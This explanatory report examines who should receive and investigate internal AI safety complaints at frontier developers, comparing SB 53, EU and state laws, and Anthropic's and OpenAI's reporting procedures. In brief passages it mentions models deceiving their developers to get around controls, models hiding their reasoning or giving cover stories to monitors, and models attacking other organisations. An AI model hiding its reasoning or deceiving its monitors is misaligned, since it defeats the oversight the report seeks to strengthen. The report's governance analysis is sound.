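# Who should receive and investigate internal AI safety complaints

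## Safety frameworks, complaints and the law on handling them

An internal AI safety complaint is a safety concern that an employee of a frontier developer raises inside the company rather than with a regulator or the press. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A complaint can begin as a remark in a meeting, and it becomes a report once the employee formally submits it. Someone then has to find out whether it is right and act on it. Choosing who should do this is hard because the people who understand a complaint best are often the people it is about.

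Many complaints are judged against the company's safety framework, its published rules on what it must test and which safeguards it must have before it trains, uses or releases a model. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In outline, the developer identifies capabilities that would be dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests new models against those thresholds and commits to certain safeguards if a model crosses one.

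Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, made them binding on the largest companies. The act, as archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework. This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Its framework must describe, among other things, how it sets thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and manages risks from models it uses only in-house. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

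A million dollars is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue, so the fine is a weak deterrent. The more important change is that an employee who reports that the company skipped a test its framework requires is now alleging a breach of state law.

In a noncompliance complaint, someone claims that the company, or a person in it, has broken the company's safety framework. In a risk-judgement complaint, someone claims that a decision is too dangerous, whether or not it breaks a rule. The think tank LawAI gives an example in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 passed. In it, internal tests show that a model, after a little manipulation by the user, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a bioweapon, and the company releases the model anyway. An employee who worked on the tests may have good reason to object but be unable to point to a rule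 that anyone broke.

### Why staff see problems first

A breach of a safety framework is often an omission, such as a team not running a test, running it on an earlier version of the model, or leaving a safeguard off during internal use. The published report looks the same to outsiders whether or not the breach occurred, but the person who ran the test has the logs. Under SB 53, large developers need only publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and they can redact what they must to protect trade secrets or security.

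In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue more generally that employees are better placed than any regulator to notice a risk, because AI changes quickly and few people outside the companies understand the technology or the culture. They also cite figures from other industries, where whistleblowers bring to light 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. These figures need some care, because Koch runs an organisation that campaigns for whistleblowers, and because fraud is a familiar offence with a legal definition, which an unsafe release may not be. They are a decent reason to build a channel for complaints, but they don't show how many framework breaches it would catch.

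### Who could receive a complaint

An employee's own manager will often hear of a problem first. Beyond the manager, the candidates are these:

- A responsible scaling officer. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the executive who oversees the RSP.
- Legal or compliance staff, who handle allegations of misconduct in most large companies. Their client is the company, and the employee who complains is not.
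- An internal advisory group. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises management under the Preparedness Framework.
- The board of directors, or one of its committees. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety decisions.
- Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who elect members of its board.
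- An ombudsperson, a neutral person outside the management line who hears concerns in confidence. Only some kinds of ombudsperson may investigate.

Any of these could be the recipient, meaning the person or body the employee addresses the complaint to. More work follows once the complaint has been received.

### One complaint, six jobs

Someone has to receive the complaint and log it. Someone then has to sort it by urgency and by whether it alleges a breach or questions a judgement. An investigator gathers the evidence and establishes the facts. A person with authority then decides on a remedy, which might be anything from rerunning a test to halting a release. Somebody else should oversee the process and notice when a report goes missing. Finally, the employee who complained needs to hear the outcome. Companies often give the routine parts to a case manager, who logs the report, passes it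 to an investigator and tracks it until it is closed.

Suppose the executive who approves a company's model releases is also the designated recipient of its internal safety complaints. He has approved the release of a new model. The company's framework requires the final version to pass a test for help with biological weapons, but an engineer notices that the testers used a version from three weeks earlier, before some further training. She reports this to the executive, who treats it as a technical disagreement and asks his own team whether the two versions differ in any way that matters. The team tells him that they don't. He decides that nothing needs fixing, thanks the engineer, and tells the board in his next note that one concern was raised and resolved.

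He need not have lied at any point, and he may even be right about the model. But nobody independent of the release decision ever looked at the evidence, and the board cannot tell this case from one in which he was badly wrong. He is an implicated recipient: his own decision is the subject of the complaint. (The term also covers anyone who reports to such a person.)

Splitting the jobs also has drawbacks. Each extra person who reads the file might guess who wrote it, and each handover takes time. The six jobs don't need six different people, and one person can both receive and sort complaints without much harm. In the example, the people who investigate the decision and oversee the investigation need to be separate from the person who made it.

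### What a recipient needs

Six criteria help to compare the candidates. One is technical understanding, since a recipient who cannot tell a trivial change in a test from one that ruins the result will dismiss good complaints and escalate bad ones. Another is independence from the decision complained about, though not necessarily from the company. A head of security may be a good person to investigate a skipped biology test but a poor one to investigate a theft of model weights, where their own decisions may be at issue.

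A recipient also needs access to evidence such as test results, logs and internal messages, without having to ask the accused for it. If the complaint turns out to be right, the recipient needs to be able to stop or change what it is about, or at least reach someone who can.

Discretion means protecting both the employee's identity and the company's secrets. Leaving the employee's name off the form may not be enough, because in a team of five the content of a complaint can reveal who wrote it.

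The last test is speed. How quickly a complaint must be handled depends on the release schedule and sometimes on the law. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A company may well discover such an incident through an internal complaint.

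These tests conflict. Someone close to the work tends to understand it, have the evidence and be able to act quickly, but also tends to be close to the decision. An outsider is independent but may have to wait weeks for a technical explanation.

### The legal minimum in California

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. The section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), gives certain employees of any frontier developer legal protection from retaliation when they disclose certain information. It also requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

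Both parts apply to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents are of four kinds:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death, injury or property damage;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
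- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A safety tester or a security engineer should fall within the definition, but a data engineer who happens to see a doctored test result may well fall outside it. Earlier drafts were broader. LawAI described one that protected both employees and contractors, and the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) suggest that a later amendment replaced "employee" with "covered employee".

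SB 53 protects a complaint if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law's rules for developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

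The law therefore protects noncompliance complaints more broadly than risk-judgement complaints. The narrow definition of "covered employee" matters less for a noncompliance complaint, because California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, whether to the government or inside the company. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees who report violations of SB 53 itself. Section 1102.5 does not cover a risk-judgement complaint, because it requires a suspected violation. An employee who thinks a lawful decision is reckless has SB 53's protection only if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic as the statute defines it.

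The list of protected recipients is also short. Outside the company, it consists of the Attorney General and federal authorities. Inside, it covers anyone with authority over the employee and any other covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Read literally, the list includes an executive in the employee's management line, but it includes a compliance lawyer only if the lawyer has authority over the employee or is also a covered employee. It seems to exclude an outside ombudsperson or a trustee of the LTBT. A court might read the list more generously, but a company that wants staff to report to either of them would do well to promise the same protection in its own policy.

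The anonymous channel has a lower threshold of belief, requiring only good faith. The developer must update the person who made the disclosure every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.

The duty to share has an exception for any officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. However, no provision forbids the developer from showing that person the file, and the exception does not cover accused managers below the rank of officer.

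SB 53's million-dollar penalty covers violations involving the framework, published documents, false statements and incident reports, so it does not apply directly to a badly run complaint channel. It may apply indirectly. A framework must describe the internal governance practices the developer uses to ensure that it carries the framework out, so a developer that includes its complaint procedure in the framework arguably binds itself to follow it. A large developer is also forbidden to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that announces full compliance while a report remains uninvestigated will have trouble showing that its statement was reasonable.

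### The legal minimum in the European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive predates the AI laws and covers employers in general. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (EUR-Lex, consolidated text, 2019) requires member states to ensure that private employers with 50 or more workers set up internal reporting channels. Details vary because each state writes the directive into its own law.

The EU directive covers a much wider range of people than California's law. Contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, former staff and job applicants can all qualify for protection, although an employer only has to open its internal channel to its workers. The directive is narrower in one respect, because a report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the listed fields. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, but a complaint based only on a judgement about risk may not qualify.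 The directive's provision for anonymity is also weaker, since each member state decides whether employers must accept anonymous reports.

The directive is more specific about procedure than SB 53. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days. It must designate "an impartial person or department" to follow up on reports and keep in touch with the person who made them. That person or department may also receive the reports, and an outside firm may run the channel. The employer must give feedback within a reasonable time, at most three months after the acknowledgement.

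The directive defines "follow-up" as action to assess whether the allegation is accurate and, where relevant, to address the breach, so the term covers both investigation and remedy. It defines "feedback" as telling the employee what action the employer plans to take or has taken, and on what grounds. The three-month limit applies to feedback, so an employer can meet it while the investigation is still open.

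Article 87 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to infringements of that Act. The European Commission said protection would start on 2 August 2026, in a statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, and eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the same date. Some member states may lag behind, according to the explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Before August 2026, an employee had to fit a complaint about AI into one of the directive's existing fields, such as product safety or data protection.

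The date for whistleblowers is not certain, because the Commission's statement came before the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 that postponed part of the AI Act, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) explains. The date most likely held, since enforcement still began on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The directive also lets staff bypass the company and report directly to an authority, and the EU's AI Office runs an anonymous online tool for people with a professional connection to the providers it supervises.

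### What the laws leave open

Neither SB 53 nor the directive specifies which officer must investigate. California's monthly update presupposes an investigation, but section 1107.1 doesn't specify who conducts it, how independent that person must be, what evidence they may see or when they must finish. The directive requires impartiality, but it lets the employer choose the person and sets no standard of technical competence. A company could satisfy the wording of SB 53 with the all-purpose executive of the earlier example, as long as he wrote to the engineer every month and passed the file to the board every quarter. The directive's impartiality rule ought to exclude him from that case, but somebody would first have to notice the conflict of interest.

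Later state laws have not filled the gap. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and none of the ten section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) concerns whistleblowing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also finds no whistleblower provisions in the Act in its summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Staff in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which, as Ganz and Koch point out, covers dangers to public health and safety.

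Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's internal process almost word for word, and neither law specifies who should investigate. The statutes do not support Davis Wright Tremaine's claim that Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous process, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

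From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act's framework and transparency rules. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls as well, including whether it has designated senior staff to carry out the rules and given them enough power. An auditor could therefore ask who handles complaints, but the audit does not expressly cover the whistleblower section.

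Connecticut has made the one clear improvement in handling complaints against senior people. Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) took effect on 1 October 2026 and gives large developers until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous internal reporting process. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company may not share the report, or any update on it, with that person. In other respects the law is weaker than California's. It requires "reasonable" updates instead of monthly ones, its internal process covers catastrophic dangers but not breaches of a safety framework, and the penalty is at most $1,000 per violation. The law does not specify who should investigate reports.

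When LawAI surveyed federal law before SB 53 passed, Congress had enacted no significant AI legislation, and federal statutes protected private-sector whistleblowers only in particular industries or on particular subjects, such as railway safety and food processing. LawAI wanted a federal AI statute with a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a government office to receive disclosures. That would give staff another place to report concerns, but it would not determine who investigates them inside the company.

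Ganz and Koch recommend that the internal channel be independent of executive management and the legal team, ideally governed by the board and with an option to report to the board directly. On that view, neither an executive such as Anthropic's RSO nor the company's lawyers should control the channel, though their knowledge may be useful once an investigation has begun.

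## Sorting a complaint when it arrives

The label a complaint gets on arrival usually determines whether it is investigated, because companies treat an allegation of wrongdoing differently from a difference of opinion. Most safety complaints are of four kinds: noncompliance with the framework, misconduct by a person, disagreement with a risk judgement, and retaliation. Each kind requires different evidence and often a different recipient.

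### Four kinds of complaint

Anthropic found instances of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy when it reviewed its record in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The late tests were the clearest breach, because anyone could confirm them by checking the dates, but they were probably the least dangerous. Only an expert could judge how much the weak tests had missed.

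Whether a company has broken a rule can also depend on how one reads it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by launching GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this and said that it was complying with California law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. But the description of the risk beside that requirement refers to models that can also act autonomously for long periods, so careful readers could disagree about which models need the safeguards.

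A misconduct complaint accuses a person of breaking the law or a company policy. If a manager is accused of deleting the failed runs from a test log before the people approving a release saw it, the investigator needs to find out what the manager did and why, and should give the manager a chance to respond. Deleting the runs may also breach the company's safety framework, but plenty of misconduct doesn't. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the RSP. Anthropic leaves other misconduct to separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote.

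*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, is the best recent illustration of risk-judgement complaints. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, and a fear voiced to a reporter is not yet an internal complaint, but it is easy to see what the complaint would be.

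An employee could hold all of these views even if the company fully followed its framework. In reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Both replies could be true, and the employees could still be right about the remaining danger.

Some of what the employees described can be checked, though. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or given cover stories to the people monitoring them. If an employee had seen this in a test and knew that the release reviewers had not, her complaint would contain a factual claim as well as an opinion about the release.

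A retaliation complaint alleges that the company punished someone for raising a concern. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. They allege that the company used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

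To settle a case like this, an investigator would have to find out who decided on the dismissals, what that person knew about the employees' criticism, and how the company had treated others who shared similar information. It should not matter whether the criticism was correct. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbade retaliation even when a good-faith concern turned out to be unsubstantiated.

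AIWI cites research in which people who had complained internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This may only mean that most people complain to their employer first, so it doesn't show that complaining outside the company is safer. It is still a good reason to expect and plan for retaliation complaints.

### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, sorts complaints into two tracks: "Misconduct", which includes retaliation, and "AI Safety Concerns", which are good-faith concerns that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

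To investigate misconduct, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and then gives any credible allegation to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator or another suitable team then tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.

When OpenAI receives a safety concern, its Compliance team and subject-matter experts check whether the right people made, or are making, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that it was a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people were involved, or they may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC. OpenAI states that this process "is not considered a formal investigation in nature".

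Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is the first example on OpenAI's list of safety concerns. The list of misconduct includes violations of AI safety law, but it includes violations of OpenAI's own AI safety policies only if they are intentional. OpenAI does not attach that condition to its security policies. A careless breach of a security rule is therefore misconduct, while a careless breach of the safety framework apparently is not. (The policy's general definition of misconduct covers breaches of any company policy, which confuses matters, but the specific entry on AI safety requires intent.)

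The intent condition was new. In its 2024 policy, OpenAI listed violations of AI safety policies as examples of reportable concerns, under a heading about misconduct and without mentioning intent. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI referred staff to that policy and promised to "track and appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance and to take corrective action where reports were substantiated. That promise is hard to reconcile with a process that OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. Even if an informal review is sometimes appropriate, as OpenAI could argue, reviewers who establish only that the right people made a decision have not found out whether the framework was breached. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026),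 and that version would be a good place to resolve this.

### A complaint that fits both tracks

Suppose the engineer who reported that the biology test used a three-week-old version of the model works at OpenAI. Her evidence is two version numbers.

There are at least three possible explanations. Perhaps nobody noticed the mismatch, in which case the breach was an accident and belongs with the safety concerns. Perhaps the team lead noticed but honestly thought the later training was too minor to matter. The framework offers some support for that view, since it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a fine-tuned version of a model already found to be below the High threshold, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. Or perhaps he knew the team should rerun the test and skipped it to keep the launch date, which would be an intentional violation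 and therefore misconduct.

The cases have the same version numbers and differ only in what the team lead knew. To find that out, investigators have to read his messages and interview him. Only the misconduct track includes those steps, so whoever sorts the complaint has to guess at his intent before anyone has looked for evidence of it.

| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide with enough information? |
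| Who looks into it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance and subject-matter experts, with no conflict check specified |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | No set method |
| Possible results | A finding, discipline, changes to policy | Acceptance as a business or policy decision, or escalation |

If Compliance treats the report as a safety concern, it may ask an expert whether three weeks of training could matter. If the expert says probably not and the release had the usual approvals, Compliance could close the file without anyone having read the messages. The policy specifies no check for whether the expert works for the team lead.

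If the complaint went to the misconduct track instead, an investigator might interview the team lead, conclude that he made an honest mistake and close the case. The released model would still be untested, even though the engineer wanted someone to run the test.

The choice also depends on the law. OpenAI has designated a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. In it, OpenAI says that models within its scope go through a set of automated tests before deployment. If the old version's results don't count, the company may have failed to comply with that framework, which would violate state law. OpenAI's policy treats any violation of AI safety law as misconduct, even if it was unintentional. A breach of the Preparedness Framework alone might not be illegal, because some of the practices in it go beyond OpenAI's legal duties. Whoever sorts the complaint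 therefore needs to check both documents.

An employee who thinks Compliance chose the wrong track may have little recourse. As AIWI notes, internal policies don't create legally enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them.

### Asking and reporting at Anthropic

Anthropic employees can ask about a possible breach without reporting one. The company says it added this option for informal inquiries in a new version of its policy on reporting RSP noncompliance, which it released to staff in February 2026 and posted publicly on 24 March.

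Someone who files a formal report alleges that a breach has happened, which gives the company something to investigate. An inquiry may only be a question about whether something would be a breach, and a satisfactory answer can end it.

This option is useful because four versions of the RSP took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, so even a careful employee might not know which rule applied to a test conducted in April. She may also not want to accuse a colleague just to find out.

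It also means that an inquiry about a real breach can end at the informal stage. Suppose the engineer asks whether the biology test has to use the final version of the model, and someone close to the release tells her that small updates don't count. She assumes he knows the rules better and drops it. Nobody has alleged anything, so nobody investigates, and the quarterly disclosures to directors that SB 53 requires may well omit the exchange. A company can reduce this risk by logging inquiries and by requiring whoever answers one to open a report if the facts described would amount to a breach, even if the employee didn't allege one.

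Risk-judgement complaints fit less easily into Anthropic's channels. In its account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists an emergency system for incidents, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for potential violations of the RSP. On that description, an employee who thinks a permitted release is reckless would have to use the forum. SB 53 requires a broader anonymous process, which must also accept covered employees' warnings of catastrophic danger. Anthropic did expand its reporting channels in the February update.

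### Should disagreement have its own track?

There is a good case for keeping disagreements out of misconduct investigations. OpenAI argues that safety concerns are often best discussed through normal business channels, because resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". It also says that people can disagree about them in good faith. Under its Preparedness Framework, deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not only test scores. Two competent testers could reach different conclusions from the same results without either doing anything wrong. If anyone who lost such an argument could start a misconduct investigation, staff might stop writing down their doubts. The investigators might also be lawyers or HR specialists with no way of telling who was right.

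The 2026 policy also improves on the previous one in this respect. In 2024, OpenAI referred concerns about launches and other business decisions to the team responsible for the subject, which could be the team that had made the decision. Compliance now tracks each concern and can take it to the board's SSC.

But almost any breach can be described as a judgement. The team lead who skipped the test can say that he judged it unnecessary, and the reviewers can then file the complaint as a business decision that the appropriate people made. Something similar can happen before a complaint reaches any formal track. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives ignored the warnings in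 order to meet release deadlines, apparently without anyone establishing whether the employees were right. Months later OpenAI's models attacked other organisations, though this doesn't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attacks.

OpenAI's test has another weakness when the complaint is about the decision-makers. Employees who think executives are out of touch with the risks, as some told Mills, already know who made the decision and may accept that the executives had all the information. A reviewer could therefore answer yes to both of OpenAI's questions without addressing the complaint. Only someone with authority over those executives could act on it, which in most companies means the board.

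A separate track therefore makes sense for risk judgements, but noncompliance complaints should not be on it. Whether the company ran a required test is a question of fact, and investigators can answer it without accusing anyone of misconduct. OpenAI already investigates safety incidents in roughly this way. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists "employee escalation" as one way of detecting an incident, after which a response team establishes the incident's root cause, scope and impact. The team investigates regardless of intent. OpenAI could treat a reported breach of its framework the same way.

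### A sorting procedure

Whoever sorts a complaint could ask these questions, in this order:

1. Is harm under way, or will the decision take effect before anyone can look into it? If so, alert the incident team or someone who can pause the decision, and finish sorting afterwards.
2. What facts does the complaint allege? List them separately from the employee's opinion of them.
3. Would any of those facts, if true, breach the safety framework, the law or another company policy? Use the version of the framework that applied at the time. If the answer is yes or unclear, investigate, whatever anyone intended.
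4. Is there any sign that someone acted knowingly or dishonestly? If so, add a misconduct investigation. Keep the factual investigation going even if that person turns out to be blameless.
5. Has anyone lost a job, duties or access after raising the concern? If so, open a separate retaliation case, and don't wait to find out whether the original concern was right.
6. What disagreement remains once the facts are clear? Send it to someone who has authority over the decision but did not make it.

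For the engineer's complaint, the third question is enough to start an investigation, and the first step is to compare two version numbers, which takes minutes. Investigating every possible breach need not take long if most investigations begin with a check this quick. The procedure also handles the fears about unreleased models better than a single label would. An investigator can find out whether a model hid its reasoning and whether the release reviewers knew, then pass the disagreement about the release to someone senior along with those facts. A case manager who receives ten similar complaints should send them up together, because each one, reviewed separately, could be dismissed as the view of one unhappy employee.

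The case manager can propose the label, but a second person from outside the team whose decision is in question should confirm it. That person needs to understand the framework well enough to recognise a breach. The employee should also see the label and be able to contest it. This is possible even with anonymous reports, since OpenAI's Integrity Line lets Compliance exchange messages with employees without learning who they are.

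Complaints that the company labels as pure disagreement need the closest checking, because they can end without anyone gathering evidence. Someone who had no part in the original sorting should reread those files before the company closes them. The company should also change a complaint's label when new evidence warrants it. If the version numbers lead an investigator to a message in which the team lead admits skipping the test to save time, the engineer's complaint has become a misconduct case as well.

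## Sending complaints to a responsible scaling officer or to legal and compliance staff

Anthropic and OpenAI both send safety complaints to management first. At Anthropic, the Integrity and Compliance team receives reports of possible framework breaches and manages the cases, and the responsible scaling officer investigates them by default. At OpenAI, the Compliance team runs the Integrity Line and reviews safety concerns with subject-matter experts, but OpenAI's policy does not require the team to appoint an investigator.

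Outsiders know much less about other developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), a survey form from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists bodies that might be responsible, including the board or its audit committee, executive management, HR, and the "Compliance/Legal department". Compliance and legal staff do different work and owe different duties, so a company that ticks the "Compliance/Legal department" box reveals little about who reads its reports. Anthropic's policy was still private when it filled in the form, and it told the institute that it expected to share more soon.

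### How Anthropic's route has changed

The RSO has been central to Anthropic's arrangements from the start. Anthropic promised to appoint one in the first version of its RSP, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. It then let employees report concerns to the RSO anonymously, as it announced in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*. One reader of that post suggested that if Anthropic did not want to publish the reporting policy, it could have an outside auditor review the policy and publish an opinion. Under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could still use the channel to notify the RSO.

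Anthropic published the reporting policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff could report anonymously to the responsible scaling officer (RSO) through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool. The RSO at the time was Jared Kaplan, who is also a co-founder and the chief science officer. Reports about the RSO went to Anthropic's president. The channel also seemed open to research partners and outside organisations that test Anthropic's models.

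Anthropic says the February 2026 revision, which introduced informal inquiries, also aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP. Staff can now choose between recipients. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the options to include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

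These extra recipients may help less than they seem to, because the RSO investigates by default. An employee who doesn't trust the RSO can write to another executive, but somebody still has to reassign the case, and she may have to explain why she wants that.

Anthropic's log of RSP updates, which runs to 26 May 2026, lists no later revision of the reporting policy. Version 3.4 of the RSP took effect on 8 July, and none of its five changes alters who receives complaints. One may affect who can make them, because it changes who can read the full Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to set out the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to the full text. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. It cites the company's growth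 and the sensitivity of some of the information, which are fair reasons, but employees who get the redacted version cannot object to the passages removed from it.

### One report at Anthropic

Suppose the engineer who noticed that the biology test used a three-week-old version of the model works at Anthropic and anonymously reports the problem as a breach of the RSP.

The Integrity and Compliance team sees the report first and opens a case. If the person who filed it addressed it to a particular executive, that executive sees it too. The responsible scaling officer sees it next, as the investigator, and then has to ask the testers which version they used. The testers need not see the report, but they will learn from the question what somebody has noticed, and in a small team they may guess who it was.

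If the responsible scaling officer (RSO) finds a breach, they can have the test rerun. The CEO must be told if the result bears on a Risk Report or a release that follows from one, because the CEO and the RSO approve these together. The board learns of the complaint in a quarterly update, whether or not the RSO substantiated it, and sooner if it was substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

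The RSP contains no promise that the engineer will hear the result. Her right to monthly updates comes from SB 53 and applies only if she counts as a covered employee.

### The same report at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the engineer's report arrives through the Integrity Line, and the Compliance team reads it first. OpenAI says it cannot use the metadata to identify someone who reports anonymously. If the engineer tells her manager instead, the manager sees the report before Compliance does and must pass it on promptly.

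If OpenAI's Compliance team treats a report as a safety concern, subject-matter experts see it next. The AI Whistleblower Initiative points out that OpenAI does not make clear whether these experts work inside the company. No one else has to see the report unless the experts and Compliance escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

More people see a complaint if Compliance treats it as misconduct. An investigation team takes over, often with HR, and OpenAI may notify the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious. After gathering the facts, the investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then takes them to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". OpenAI does not define the appropriate manager. It checks for conflicts of interest earlier, when it assigns the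 case, so at this step it could miss a conflict that emerged only during the investigation. For example, the manager consulted might be a team lead's boss, who pressed for the launch date that led the team lead to skip a test.

AIWI welcomed OpenAI's new deadlines for acknowledging a report within two business days and giving an update within 30 days, but both appear only in the section on misconduct. An employee who reports a safety concern anonymously will hear when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for that.

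### What the RSO decides

The RSO's duties under the RSP include "receiving and addressing reports of potential instances of noncompliance". Most of the RSO's other duties involve decisions that might themselves lead to a report.

| Matter | What the RSO does | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | Approves them and decides whether the risk assessment is adequate | The CEO, jointly. The board and the LTBT receive the result and must sometimes approve it too |
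| Developing and deploying models | Approves the relevant decisions | The CEO, for plans that follow from a Risk Report |
| The meaning of the RSP | Makes judgement calls on how to interpret and apply it | Nobody specified |
| Resources for carrying out the RSP | Oversees whether they are sufficient | Nobody specified |
| Major contracts, such as deployment partnerships | Reviews them for consistency with the RSP | Nobody specified |
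| Changes to the RSP | Proposes them | The CEO, jointly. The board approves them after consulting the LTBT |

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal risk argument, which holds that its models add little to the danger other developers already create. In other cases, they learn of the decision after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it.

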